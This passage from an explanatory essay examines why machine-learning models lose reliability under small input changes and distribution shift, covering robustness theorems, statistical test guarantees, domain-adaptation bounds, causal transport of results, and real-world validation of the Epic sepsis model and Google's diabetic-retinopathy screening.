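A gap between the classes removes the problem. Suppose no patient ever scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Any two patients with different verdicts are then at least 0.2 apart, so no change smaller than 0.1 leads from one to the other. Hornischer generalizes this using clusters, which are groups of inputs connected by chains of small steps. A trustworthy verdict has to be the same throughout a cluster but can differ between clusters. If the healthy and the ill form separate clusters, a model can meet this requirement and still tell them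 apart.

He doubts that this helps in general, because many tasks include very similar cases with different correct answers. Diagnosing pneumonia seems likely to be one of these tasks, since the disease develops gradually.

A gap between classes in the data also doesn't make a model robust if the model puts its boundary too close to one class. In an example from *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023), standard software trains a model on five numbers. The correct answer is 0 for the numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and 1 for 0.7 and 1.0. The model gets all five right, so its training accuracy doesn't reveal that its boundary is at about 0.695. A tiny reduction in the input 0.7 changes the answer, whereas a boundary at 0.55 would have left a margin of 0.15 on both sides.

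Computer scientists had noticed the basic difficulty earlier. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) observes that local robustness cannot hold at every point unless the model is "entirely degenerate", because some points are always arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Hornischer's larger contribution is a result that doesn't require connected inputs or any measure of distance.

### Four principles that conflict

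The general result concerns any notion of robustness and trustworthiness that satisfies four principles. Hornischer illustrates them with a model that classifies handwritten digits.

- *Factivity*: if the model robustly shows some behaviour on an input, it shows that behaviour on that input.
- *Robustness*: whenever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- *Countermodels*: if a trustworthy behaviour is sometimes absent, there is some input on which it is robustly absent. An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 may only just fail to count as a 7, but a clear 2 or an entirely black image should be nowhere near.
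- *Moore-closure*: if classifying images as 7 is trustworthy behaviour, then it is also trustworthy that a tiny change can't trick the model into doing so when it currently does not.

Each of these sounds reasonable, and together they imply that if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on any input similar to a given one, it shows that behaviour on all such inputs.

The proof adapts a lemma by the logician Frederic Fitch, best known for showing that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. Suppose the model doesn't classify some image near the boundary as a 7, but does classify a similar image as a 7. The model can then be tricked on the first image. Being impossible to trick is itself a trustworthy behaviour by Moore-closure, and the model lacks it on this image. Countermodels then implies that there is an image on which this behaviour is *robustly* absent, so the model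 can be tricked on that image and on every similar one. By definition, the model doesn't classify any image on which it can be tricked as a 7, so it classifies none of these similar images as a 7. But it can be tricked only if it classifies at least one of them as a 7, which is a contradiction.

The result needs few assumptions, so it extends beyond images. The input could be a loan applicant's details or a prompt for a language model. Two prompts could count as similar if they are synonymous, for example. If trustworthy behaviour is to have boundaries, at least one principle must be rejected, and which one depends on what robustness means.

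### Three versions of robustness

*Uniform* robustness uses one fixed distance for all inputs, like the step of 0.1 in the line example. Hornischer proves that it satisfies all four principles, so any behaviour robust in this sense must be constant within each cluster. He concludes that uniform robustness is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

*Non-uniform* robustness requires each verdict to stay the same under all changes up to some size, but that size may shrink as the input gets closer to the boundary. On the line, "pneumonia" at 0.8 holds under any change smaller than 0.3, and "pneumonia" at 0.501 holds under any change smaller than 0.001, so both count as robust. This version avoids the trivial result by giving up Countermodels. The model can be tricked on inputs at the boundary itself, but never throughout a whole neighbourhood. A practical advantage is that the answer is the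 same under all the usual ways of measuring distance between images.

Hornischer nevertheless finds it too weak. He imagines a neural network that calculates the probability that an image shows a stop sign and outputs "yes" when the probability is above 0.9. Typical networks are continuous, so a small enough change to the image changes the probability only slightly. Any image above 0.9 can therefore change slightly and stay above 0.9, which makes the "yes" robust even if the network is badly trained. That change may be smaller than a computer can represent. Setting a minimum size would solve this but bring back uniform robustness and its problems.

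Even this weak version can't hold for both verdicts on the line. At exactly 0.5 the verdict is "no pneumonia", and any increase changes it. If 0.5 counted as "pneumonia" instead, any decrease would change the verdict.

*Probabilistic* robustness requires most similar inputs, rather than all of them, to get the same verdict. It gives similar inputs more weight than distant ones and counts a verdict as robust if the inputs that share it have enough of the total weight, say more than 70%. Suppose that on the line, inputs within 0.1 get equal weight and all others get none. At 0.55, the verdict "pneumonia" is robust because three quarters of the inputs between 0.45 and 0.65 share it. At 0.52, it isn't robust because the share is only 60%. Unlike the non-uniform version, this definition doesn't make every stop-sign classifier robust.

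Hornischer shows that a behaviour can be probabilistically robust everywhere it occurs without being trivial. His example has two inputs, a and b, and a threshold of two thirds. Robustness on a is measured with a weight of three quarters on a and one quarter on b, and robustness on b with a weight of one half on each. If the model shows the behaviour only on a, the behaviour is robust there. Its absence is robust on neither input, so Countermodels fails again.

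On the line, the model still isn't robust on every input, because "pneumonia" fails the 70% test everywhere between 0.5 and 0.54. However, the measure separates borderline verdicts from secure ones without requiring all similar inputs to get the same verdict.

He regards this version as promising but unsettled, partly because of a well-known problem with fixed thresholds. Suppose a model's verdicts on one X-ray are "pneumonia" and "no fracture", and each survives 80% of small changes. Both are robust at a threshold of 70%. But if the two fail independently, the pair survives only 64% of changes, so the combined report isn't robust. The choice of weights is also a problem when someone is attacking the model, because an attacker looks for the rare input that works, and giving that input a low weight doesn't prevent the attack.

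As another way forward, Hornischer suggests measuring how robust a model is. One could, for example, average the largest change to each input that leaves the model's output the same. If inputs are spread evenly along the line from 0 to 1, that average is 0.25. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, argues for going beyond any single number, and treats the amount of vulnerable data and the shape of the vulnerable regions as linked but distinct. Two models with the same average could differ greatly if one had all its weak points among the sickest patients.

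### Ways around the boundary

Other researchers avoid the theorem by requiring robustness on fewer inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires it only where the model is confident, meaning that its score for the chosen class exceeds its score for the next best class by a set margin. Suppose that on the line the score for "pneumonia" is the input itself and the score for "no pneumonia" is 1 minus the input. At 0.6 the margin is 0.2, and the input must fall by at least 0.1 to reach the boundary. The model is then globally robust to changes smaller than 0.1 over all inputs with a margin of at least 0.2. The smallest margin for which this holds measures the model's robustness, and a lower one is better.

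*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an output for inputs where the model can't certify its answer. On the line, the model might give this output from 0.45 to 0.55. Any input that gets "pneumonia" is then more than 0.1 away from any that gets "no pneumonia", so a change of 0.1 or less can't turn one into the other. A small change can still turn "pneumonia" into "can't certify", and if that also counted as a failure, the theorem would apply again. But for a hospital, sending an X-ray to a radiologist unnecessarily is usually a much smaller problem than missing a case of pneumonia.

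Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, respond to Hornischer, whose paper they call their main source of inspiration. They keep his non-uniform version but agree that ordinary distance between images makes too many classifiers robust, so they propose to base similarity on human judgement instead. A developer would mark the cases that the model has to get right, such as clear stop signs, and accept errors on others, such as parking signs or signs in extremely poor weather. Their method would then build the notion of similarity from those requirements. The developer would therefore decide which inputs matter, based on what the model is for, instead of making a demand about all inputs. They leave a formal account of "slightly different" for future work, so it isn't yet clear how the method would treat an unmarked image.

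### When the right answer changes too

All these repairs rest on the questionable assumption that a trustworthy verdict must stay the same when the input changes slightly. Suppose that patients above 0.5 on the line have pneumonia and the others do not. The model is then right about every patient, and its accuracy is perfectly robust because it would stay right however the patients were distributed along the line. By the uniform standard it still isn't trustworthy, because its verdict changes between 0.46 and 0.55, even though the correct verdict changes there too.

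Hornischer defends the Robustness principle by comparing it to the safety condition in the theory of knowledge, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. But as he states it, the condition requires only that *if* a person holds the same belief in a similar situation, the belief is true there. A person who stops believing something when it stops being true doesn't violate this condition, and neither does the perfect model on the line. The analogy therefore supports a weaker principle than the one he uses.

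A better principle would be that a model's verdict must stay the same under small changes that don't affect the correct answer. A model that a sticker causes to misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign would still fail, because the sticker doesn't change which sign it is. The chain argument no longer works, because it has to cross from patients with pneumonia to patients without it, and the correct answer changes at that step. The standard is logically consistent, although no theorem guarantees that developers can build a model that meets it, and it may be unclear whether a model has met it where experts disagree about the correct answer.

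The theorem therefore rules out one exact form of the unrestricted reading, in which the model's verdict on every input must stay the same under every change smaller than a fixed size. Another form, which requires good accuracy under every distribution, is also impossible. Neither result counts against the context-bound reading, which requires good enough performance over a limited range.

The chain argument might seem to work against that reading as well. Hornischer notes that the items in the chain can be things other than inputs, including the distribution on which people use the model. At Westlea, the invented X-ray model's overall score is 91 with no portable images and falls by a fifth of a point for every percentage point of them, reaching the floor of 90 when they make up 5% of the total. If performance always had to stay good enough after one more percentage point, it would have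 to stay good enough at 6%, 7% and eventually 100%, and the model would fail.

The context-bound reading doesn't require this, because it covers only a limited range. Suppose Westlea tells staff to send portable images to a radiologist, and expects that portable images will still make up at most 3% of those the model reads. At 3% the model scores 90.4, which is good enough. Its score of 89.8 at 6% counts against it only if Westlea could reasonably expect that many portable images to reach the model. Perhaps that many do on busy nights, and the hospital can find out by counting them.

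## How a change of context lowers a model's accuracy

Westlea's count of portable images matters because a test score's mathematical guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the test cases.

### What a test score guarantees

Let p be a model's true accuracy in some setting, meaning the share of all cases there that it would get right. Developers test it on n cases and find that it gets a share p̂ right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

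P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

Since ln 40 is about 3.69, a test on 1,000 cases gives t = √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 0.043, so the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy. Eastmoor tested 2,000 X-rays, which gives a margin of 3.0 points. Its score of 94% therefore implies a true accuracy there of roughly 91% to 97%.

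For the guarantee to hold, developers must choose the model before they see its results on the test cases because, as Grote and colleagues explain, using the same data to choose a model and to test it tends to produce scores that are too high. Suppose developers try 20 models on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best. Any of the 20 might have scored well by luck, so the right-hand side of the inequality has to be multiplied by 20, and the margin grows from 4.3 points to 5.8. The cases must also be independent, so Eastmoor would learn less from 2,000 X-rays of 400 patients than from 2,000 X-rays of different patients.

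The inequality requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the test cases, and this condition fails when the context changes. Westlea's 81% is far below Eastmoor's range, but this doesn't contradict the inequality, which applied only to Eastmoor. With 200,000 X-rays from its archive, Eastmoor could have cut its margin to 0.3 points without learning anything more about Westlea. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts, doesn't help either. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that it doesn't capture differences between the training environment and the one where people use the model.

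So someone has to judge that the new setting is similar enough to the old one. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, stress that people make this inference, separately from whatever the model has learned. They argue that statistical learning theory can't justify the inference without circularity, because the theory already assumes some such similarity.

### What can change

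A distribution over inputs x and correct answers y can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The first version combines how often each input occurs with how likely each answer is, given that input. The second combines how often each answer is correct with how likely each input is, given that answer. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) uses these factors to define three kinds of shift.

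| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The answers that go with each input | A voice assistant trained on American speakers goes on sale in India |
| Label shift | How often each answer is correct | What the inputs look like for each answer | A flu test that worked in winter is used in summer |
| Concept shift | The answers that go with each input | How often each input occurs | A spam filter moves to a user who wants the newsletters that others call spam |

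A speaker's accent can greatly affect the accuracy of speech recognition. Piratla cites a finding that leading systems got 4% of words wrong for American English and between 11% and 55% for Indian English.

Covariate shift can lower a model's accuracy even though the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same. A model learns little about inputs that were rare in training, so it makes more mistakes when they become common. Even a perfect model of P(y | x) can lose accuracy if the new setting has more ambiguous inputs, such as blurred X-rays that fit two diagnoses equally well.

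Concept shift is harder to repair because some labels in the old data are now wrong. Adding more emails from the earlier users would only make the filter more likely to mark the newsletter as spam.

Real changes often combine these kinds. Westlea's portable images look different from the others, and they probably also show pneumonia more often because they come from the sickest patients.

### How label shift changes what a positive result means

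Label shift can make a model's alarms much less trustworthy without changing its output for any patient. Suppose a model detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 people at two levels of prevalence, the share of people who have the disease.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
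|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 94.9% |

At 2% prevalence, nearly three quarters of the alarms are false because there are so many healthy people to misclassify. Doctors would have to investigate 49 false alarms to find 18 patients. Overall accuracy has still gone up, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was doing slightly better.

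Pure label shift can't lower accuracy below the lower of the model's rates for ill and healthy people. This model correctly classifies 90% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, so its accuracy will stay between 90% and 95% whatever the prevalence. A fall to 81%, like the one at Westlea, would mean that something besides prevalence had also changed.

If the doctors know the local prevalence, they can correct for label shift by redoing the calculation. The correction works only if the disease looks the same in both places. A hospital with a lower prevalence may also see patients at an earlier stage, which would lower the sensitivity as well.

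### Shortcuts and models with equal scores

Shortcuts, such as the space above the shoulders in Vandenburgh's Covid-19 example, correlate with the right answer in the training data but not in other settings. Piratla retells an anecdote about a model that was very good at recognizing photographs of tanks in a forest during testing but did no better than guessing in the field. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on clear days, so the model had learned to tell them apart by brightness. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates why the usual test misses shortcuts. The training and test photographs came from the same collection, so brightness gave the right answer in both.

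The data alone may not show which features are shortcuts. Grote and colleagues note that, outside the most obvious cases, researchers may struggle to say whether a model becomes more or less robust by using a particular correlation.

Models with the same good test score may also use different features. Suppose staff at Eastmoor usually put a small marker on X-rays of patients they think have pneumonia. One model uses the appearance of the lungs, another uses only the marker, and both get 94% of test images right. At a hospital that doesn't use markers, the first model could do as well as before, but the second would miss every case of pneumonia. If a fifth of the patients there had pneumonia, the second model's accuracy would still be 80%.

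D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models repeatedly on the same data with the same method, varying only details such as the random numbers used at the start. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but could differ much more on stress tests. For models that read photographs of the retina, one stress test used images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

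So a developer can't show that a model is robust by showing that an earlier model from the same training process was. If a seller retrains the X-ray model and it scores 94 again, Westlea still needs to test the new version on portable images. Two models that perform equally well where they are used today can respond very differently to a change next month, which also weakens the local reading.

### When people respond to the model

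Sometimes the distribution changes because people use the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*. For example, a traffic app that predicts an empty road may send enough drivers there to fill it.

In a hospital, a useful model can look inaccurate because its warnings change patients' outcomes. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are likely to get worse overnight, and 60 of them would get worse under ordinary care. The warnings lead nurses to check on all 100 more often, which keeps 40 of the 60 from getting worse. In the records, only 20 of the 100 warnings came true. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it may learn to rate such patients as safe, and the nurses may stop the extra checks.

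Perdomo and colleagues write the distribution as D(θ) to show that it depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the distribution that its own use produces. Repeated retraining leads to such a model if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error satisfies certain mathematical conditions. But stability doesn't guarantee good results. Under a stable model, nurses could ignore patients who need help, and the model's predictions could still fit the resulting records.

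A test on old records can't reveal these effects, because nobody was acting on the model's predictions when the records were made. On the context-bound reading, the range of changes should still include them whenever a prediction is meant to get someone to act.

Some people change the distribution of a model's inputs on purpose. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of spam. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a spammer who tries 500 different messages has a better than 99% chance of finding one that does. The spammer can then send that message a million times, and the filter will fail every time. The filter's average accuracy on last year's spam is therefore of little use in predicting its accuracy against this spammer. Spelda and Stritecky describe such adversaries as generating data to maximise distribution shift.

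How much attacks matter depends on who has a reason to attack the model. Spammers are likely to adapt to a spam filter, so the context-bound reading requires the filter to be robust to their efforts. It would rarely require the same of a model that reads X-rays in one hospital department, although someone committing insurance fraud might have a motive to alter images.

### A limit on how much accuracy can fall

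Theorists have tried to work out how badly a model can do in a new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for models that give yes-or-no answers. Call the old setting S, the new setting T and the model h, and let H be the class of models from which the developers chose h. In its simplest form, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

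The terms are as follows.

- ε_T(h) is the model's error rate in the new setting, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the old one.
- ½d(S, T) measures how different the inputs are. For any two models in H, some share of the inputs in each setting makes them disagree. This term is the largest gap between those shares in the two settings, over all pairs of models.
- λ is the lowest total error that any single model in H could have, adding its error rates in both settings. If λ is large, no model in H does well in both.

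The proof compares h with the model that achieves λ, which can be called h*.

1. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So its error rate is at most the error rate of h* there plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of the distance, their rate of disagreement in the new setting is at most ½d(S, T) higher than in the old one.
3. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates.

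Adding these up gives the bound, since the two error rates of h* sum to λ.

Suppose the X-ray model has an error rate of 6% at Eastmoor, the gap is 5 points and λ is 3%. Its error rate at the new hospital is then at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14%, so its accuracy is at least 86%. The accuracy could be much higher, but the bound doesn't guarantee the hospitals' minimum of 90%.

The bound is too loose to be useful at Westlea. Portable images make up half of the X-rays there and none of those at Eastmoor. If H contains two models that disagree on exactly the portable images, the gap is at least 50 points. The upper bound on the error rate is then at least 56%, while the actual rate is 19%.

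The terms are also difficult to calculate. Developers can estimate the distance without knowing any diagnoses at the new hospital, by training a program to tell the two hospitals' images apart. The easier this is, the larger the distance. But they must add an allowance for sampling error, which depends on the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of inputs to which its models can give every possible combination of answers. Even with a VC dimension of only 10 and 10,000 images from each hospital, the allowance in the theorem is about 57 points at 95% confidence. Modern neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. Nobody can calculate λ without correct answers from the new setting.

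The bound is therefore better for explaining failures than for certifying models. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes later versions that measure the distance differently and can be tighter in plausible cases, but they still include a term much like λ.

Some researchers try to reduce the distance by training models to use features that look the same in both settings. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample, showing that a model can do this and make few errors in the old setting, but still perform poorly in the new one. Suppose half the images in each setting have a bright patch, and these are the pneumonia cases in the old setting but the healthy lungs in the new one. The patch looks the same in both settings, but a model that used it to classify every old image correctly would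 get every new image wrong.

### Why one setting cannot certify another

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a cleverer method could not, in general, do without the unknown term. They consider learners that get inputs with correct answers from the old setting but only inputs, without answers, from the new one.

In their simplest example, the inputs lie along a line. The old setting contains only the odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always 0, and the new setting contains only the even-numbered points, where it is always 1. The same rule assigns the correct answers in both settings, so this is pure covariate shift. Because the points alternate, any model that divides the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. But the best threshold model for the old setting answers 0 everywhere and fails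 almost completely in the new one.

The general proof uses two possible versions of the new setting, which have the same inputs but opposite answers. The learner gets the same data either way, so whatever it produces will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Covariate shift combined with either similar inputs or a small λ therefore isn't enough to guarantee success, but similar inputs and a small λ together are. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

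These theorems are about learning a model for the new setting, but a hospital buying a finished model needs to work out how accurate it will be there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is also impossible without further assumptions. The hospital can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if the available information and assumptions determine P(y | x) there.

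At 20% prevalence, the disease model from the prevalence table raises an alarm for 220 people in every 1,000. Suppose a new clinic installs it and gets only 67 alarms per 1,000 people. If this is label shift, the prevalence has fallen to 2% and 27% of the alarms are correct. If it is covariate shift, and the alarm is the only input that matters, 82% of the alarms are still correct. The number of alarms fits both explanations. To tell which is right, the clinic has to find out which patients have the disease or know something about why the number fell.

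Estimates can still be useful when the assumptions behind them roughly hold. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's reported confidence. If the model was 94% accurate in its test, developers find the level of confidence that 94% of the test cases exceeded. If only 88% of cases at the new site exceed that level, the developers predict an accuracy of 88%. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, across many kinds of shift in images and text. But they accept that it must fail for some shifts. For example, it would predict the same accuracy at Westlea as at Eastmoor for a model whose confidence is just as high on portable images as on others.

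Spelda and Stritecky suggest showing that a method is the best available instead of trying to prove that it will be reliable. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they propose combining several methods, weighted by their past success. After n rounds, the combination's success rate is at most 1.78√(ln m / n) below that of the best of m methods. With five methods, the maximum gap is about 23 percentage points after 100 rounds and 2.3 after 10,000. This guarantee holds whatever shifts occur, but a hospital can't wait thousands of rounds for the gap to narrow, and even the best of the five methods may be too poor to use.

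The impossibility results count against the unrestricted reading, because no test could show that a model meets it. They are compatible with the context-bound reading, as long as people state their assumptions about how the settings are related. Westlea can avoid those assumptions by testing the model on 1,000 of its own X-rays, with radiologists establishing the correct answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score will again be within 4.3 points of the model's true accuracy there, until the distribution changes again. This supports testing locally, but Westlea can't tell from the test how long the result will hold.

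### What causal knowledge adds

The assumptions that connect two settings are often about causes. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask when the results of an experiment in one population can be carried over, or *transported*, to another. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each variable whose causes or distribution may differ between the populations. They then apply rules to the diagram to determine whether the result can be calculated for the new population, and from which data.

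One of their examples is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York, where people's ages are different. If age is the only relevant difference, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose the treatment works for 70% of younger people and 40% of older people. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are younger, it works for 64% of people there. If half of people in New York are younger, the predicted figure there is 55%.

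The same calculation would be wrong for some other variables. Suppose the trial recorded how well people spoke English, which was related to age but had no effect on the outcome. If the cities had the same mix of ages and differed only in how well people of each age spoke English, the Los Angeles result would apply unchanged, and weighting it by English proficiency would introduce an error. Researchers can't tell from the numbers which calculation is right, because that depends on why the populations differ.

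The same reasoning applies to a model's accuracy. Suppose Eastmoor had borrowed a portable machine and found that the model got 71% of the portable machine's images right, compared with 94% for fixed machines. If the machine were the only relevant difference between the hospitals, Westlea could have predicted its score as (0.5 × 94) + (0.5 × 71) = 82.5%. Its actual score was 81%, because the model got only 91% of the images from Westlea's fixed machines right. That lower figure could be due to chance in the tests or to another difference between the hospitals.

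Causal knowledge can't replace data that nobody has collected. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of events that occur in an intensive care unit but never in an emergency department. Data from the emergency department can't show how a model would handle them. Similarly, no formula could have predicted the score on portable images from a test that included none.

When the data do contain enough variety, developers can use causal knowledge to ask more precise questions. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a diagnostic model that depends on a blood test. Suppose it is right for 95% of patients who have had the test and 80% of those who haven't. If half the patients have had it, the overall accuracy is 87.5%. At a hospital that tests only a fifth of its patients, the overall accuracy would be 83% if the model were still right equally often in each group. But this assumes that the untested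 patients are alike in both places. If doctors at the first hospital tested everyone who looked seriously ill, the untested patients at the second will include some who are much sicker than the untested patients at the first.

Their method lets the user choose what can change and what must stay fixed. The user might allow the rate of testing to change among patients of the same age and medical history, while keeping the mix of ages and histories the same. The method then searches within those limits for the group of a given size on which the model does worst. For a real diagnostic model, the worst case had a very different mix of ages when all the patient features could shift, but almost the same mix when only how doctors order tests could shift. The second result is more useful to a hospital that expects new doctors but the same patients.

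This gives the context-bound reading a testable range of changes, but only if people correctly choose which factors are fixed and which can change. That takes knowledge of how a hospital works. A seller who has seen only the images may not know, as Westlea's staff do, that the portable machines go to the sickest patients.

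## What happened when predictive models were moved to new places

Step 3 of the argument is that the conditions of use differ from those of the test. For models with one narrow task, such as predicting a disease, the most direct evidence of how much this matters comes from *external validation*, testing a model on data from a place that wasn't involved in building it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers had properly checked how well it worked. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells health records software, released the model in 2018. It calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

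In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one in eight of the stays with alerts (843) involved sepsis.

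The gap can't all be attributed to the move to Michigan, because the researchers also changed what counted as a correct answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. To separate the effect of the new hospital from the effect of the new definition, a study would have to apply both definitions in both places. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

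Later work at Michigan made the choice of definition look more important. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. The model may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. That shortcut could work in any hospital where doctors order tests when they are worried, so the model might stay accurate from place to place without giving anyone an early warning.

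Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with almost none of the variation explainable by chance. Individual AUCs ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could therefore have predicted little about its own results from the average alone.

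Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the original model ran silently alongside it. The revised model's AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare and 0.92 at MetroHealth. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time performance carried over. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four places.

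Other measures varied more between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. Even with each site's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. How quickly a hospital processes blood samples therefore affects how many patients the model can help.

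The study also can't show how well a single unchanged model performs in new places, because all four health systems had first adjusted theirs to local records. It shows instead that one method could produce a good model in each place. By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with a combined 731 hospitals were using the revised model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

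### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system gave accurate readings in Thailand, but clinics had trouble fitting it into their work. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the system could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

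Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that the model required better images than clinics with few resources could provide. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said slow internet had limited her clinic to screening ten patients in the first two hours.

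Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, but an accuracy figure can leave out the rejected images. Suppose a system rejects 20 of every 100 images and reads 95% of the rest correctly. Its reported accuracy could be 95%, though only 76 of the 100 patients would get a correct reading. How bad this is depends on the system's other safeguards. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) writes that the team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a rejected image no longer automatically meant that the patient had to travel. This improved the system without making the model more robust.

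*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy during the same period, following 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened patients' sight. It caught 91.4% of those cases, while the specialists who checked the images caught 84.8%, and the two raised false alarms about equally often. Results were similarly good in India, where *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's algorithm had screened. The algorithm detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the most serious cases it missed as moderate disease, not as healthy. Google employees worked on both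 studies, which is a reason to want independent ones, but the number of patients and the range of clinics make these results hard to dismiss.

Other companies' products have done much worse at the same task. University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reports that seven algorithms performed worse than claimed on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that several algorithms tested in India caught 60% to 98% of cases and correctly cleared 14% to 96% of healthy patients, depending on the algorithm. Google's good results are therefore weak evidence that another eye-screening product would work in the same clinic.

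### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers announced models that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Some took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, as in Vandenburgh's example of the space above the shoulders. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way to find out what the models learned.

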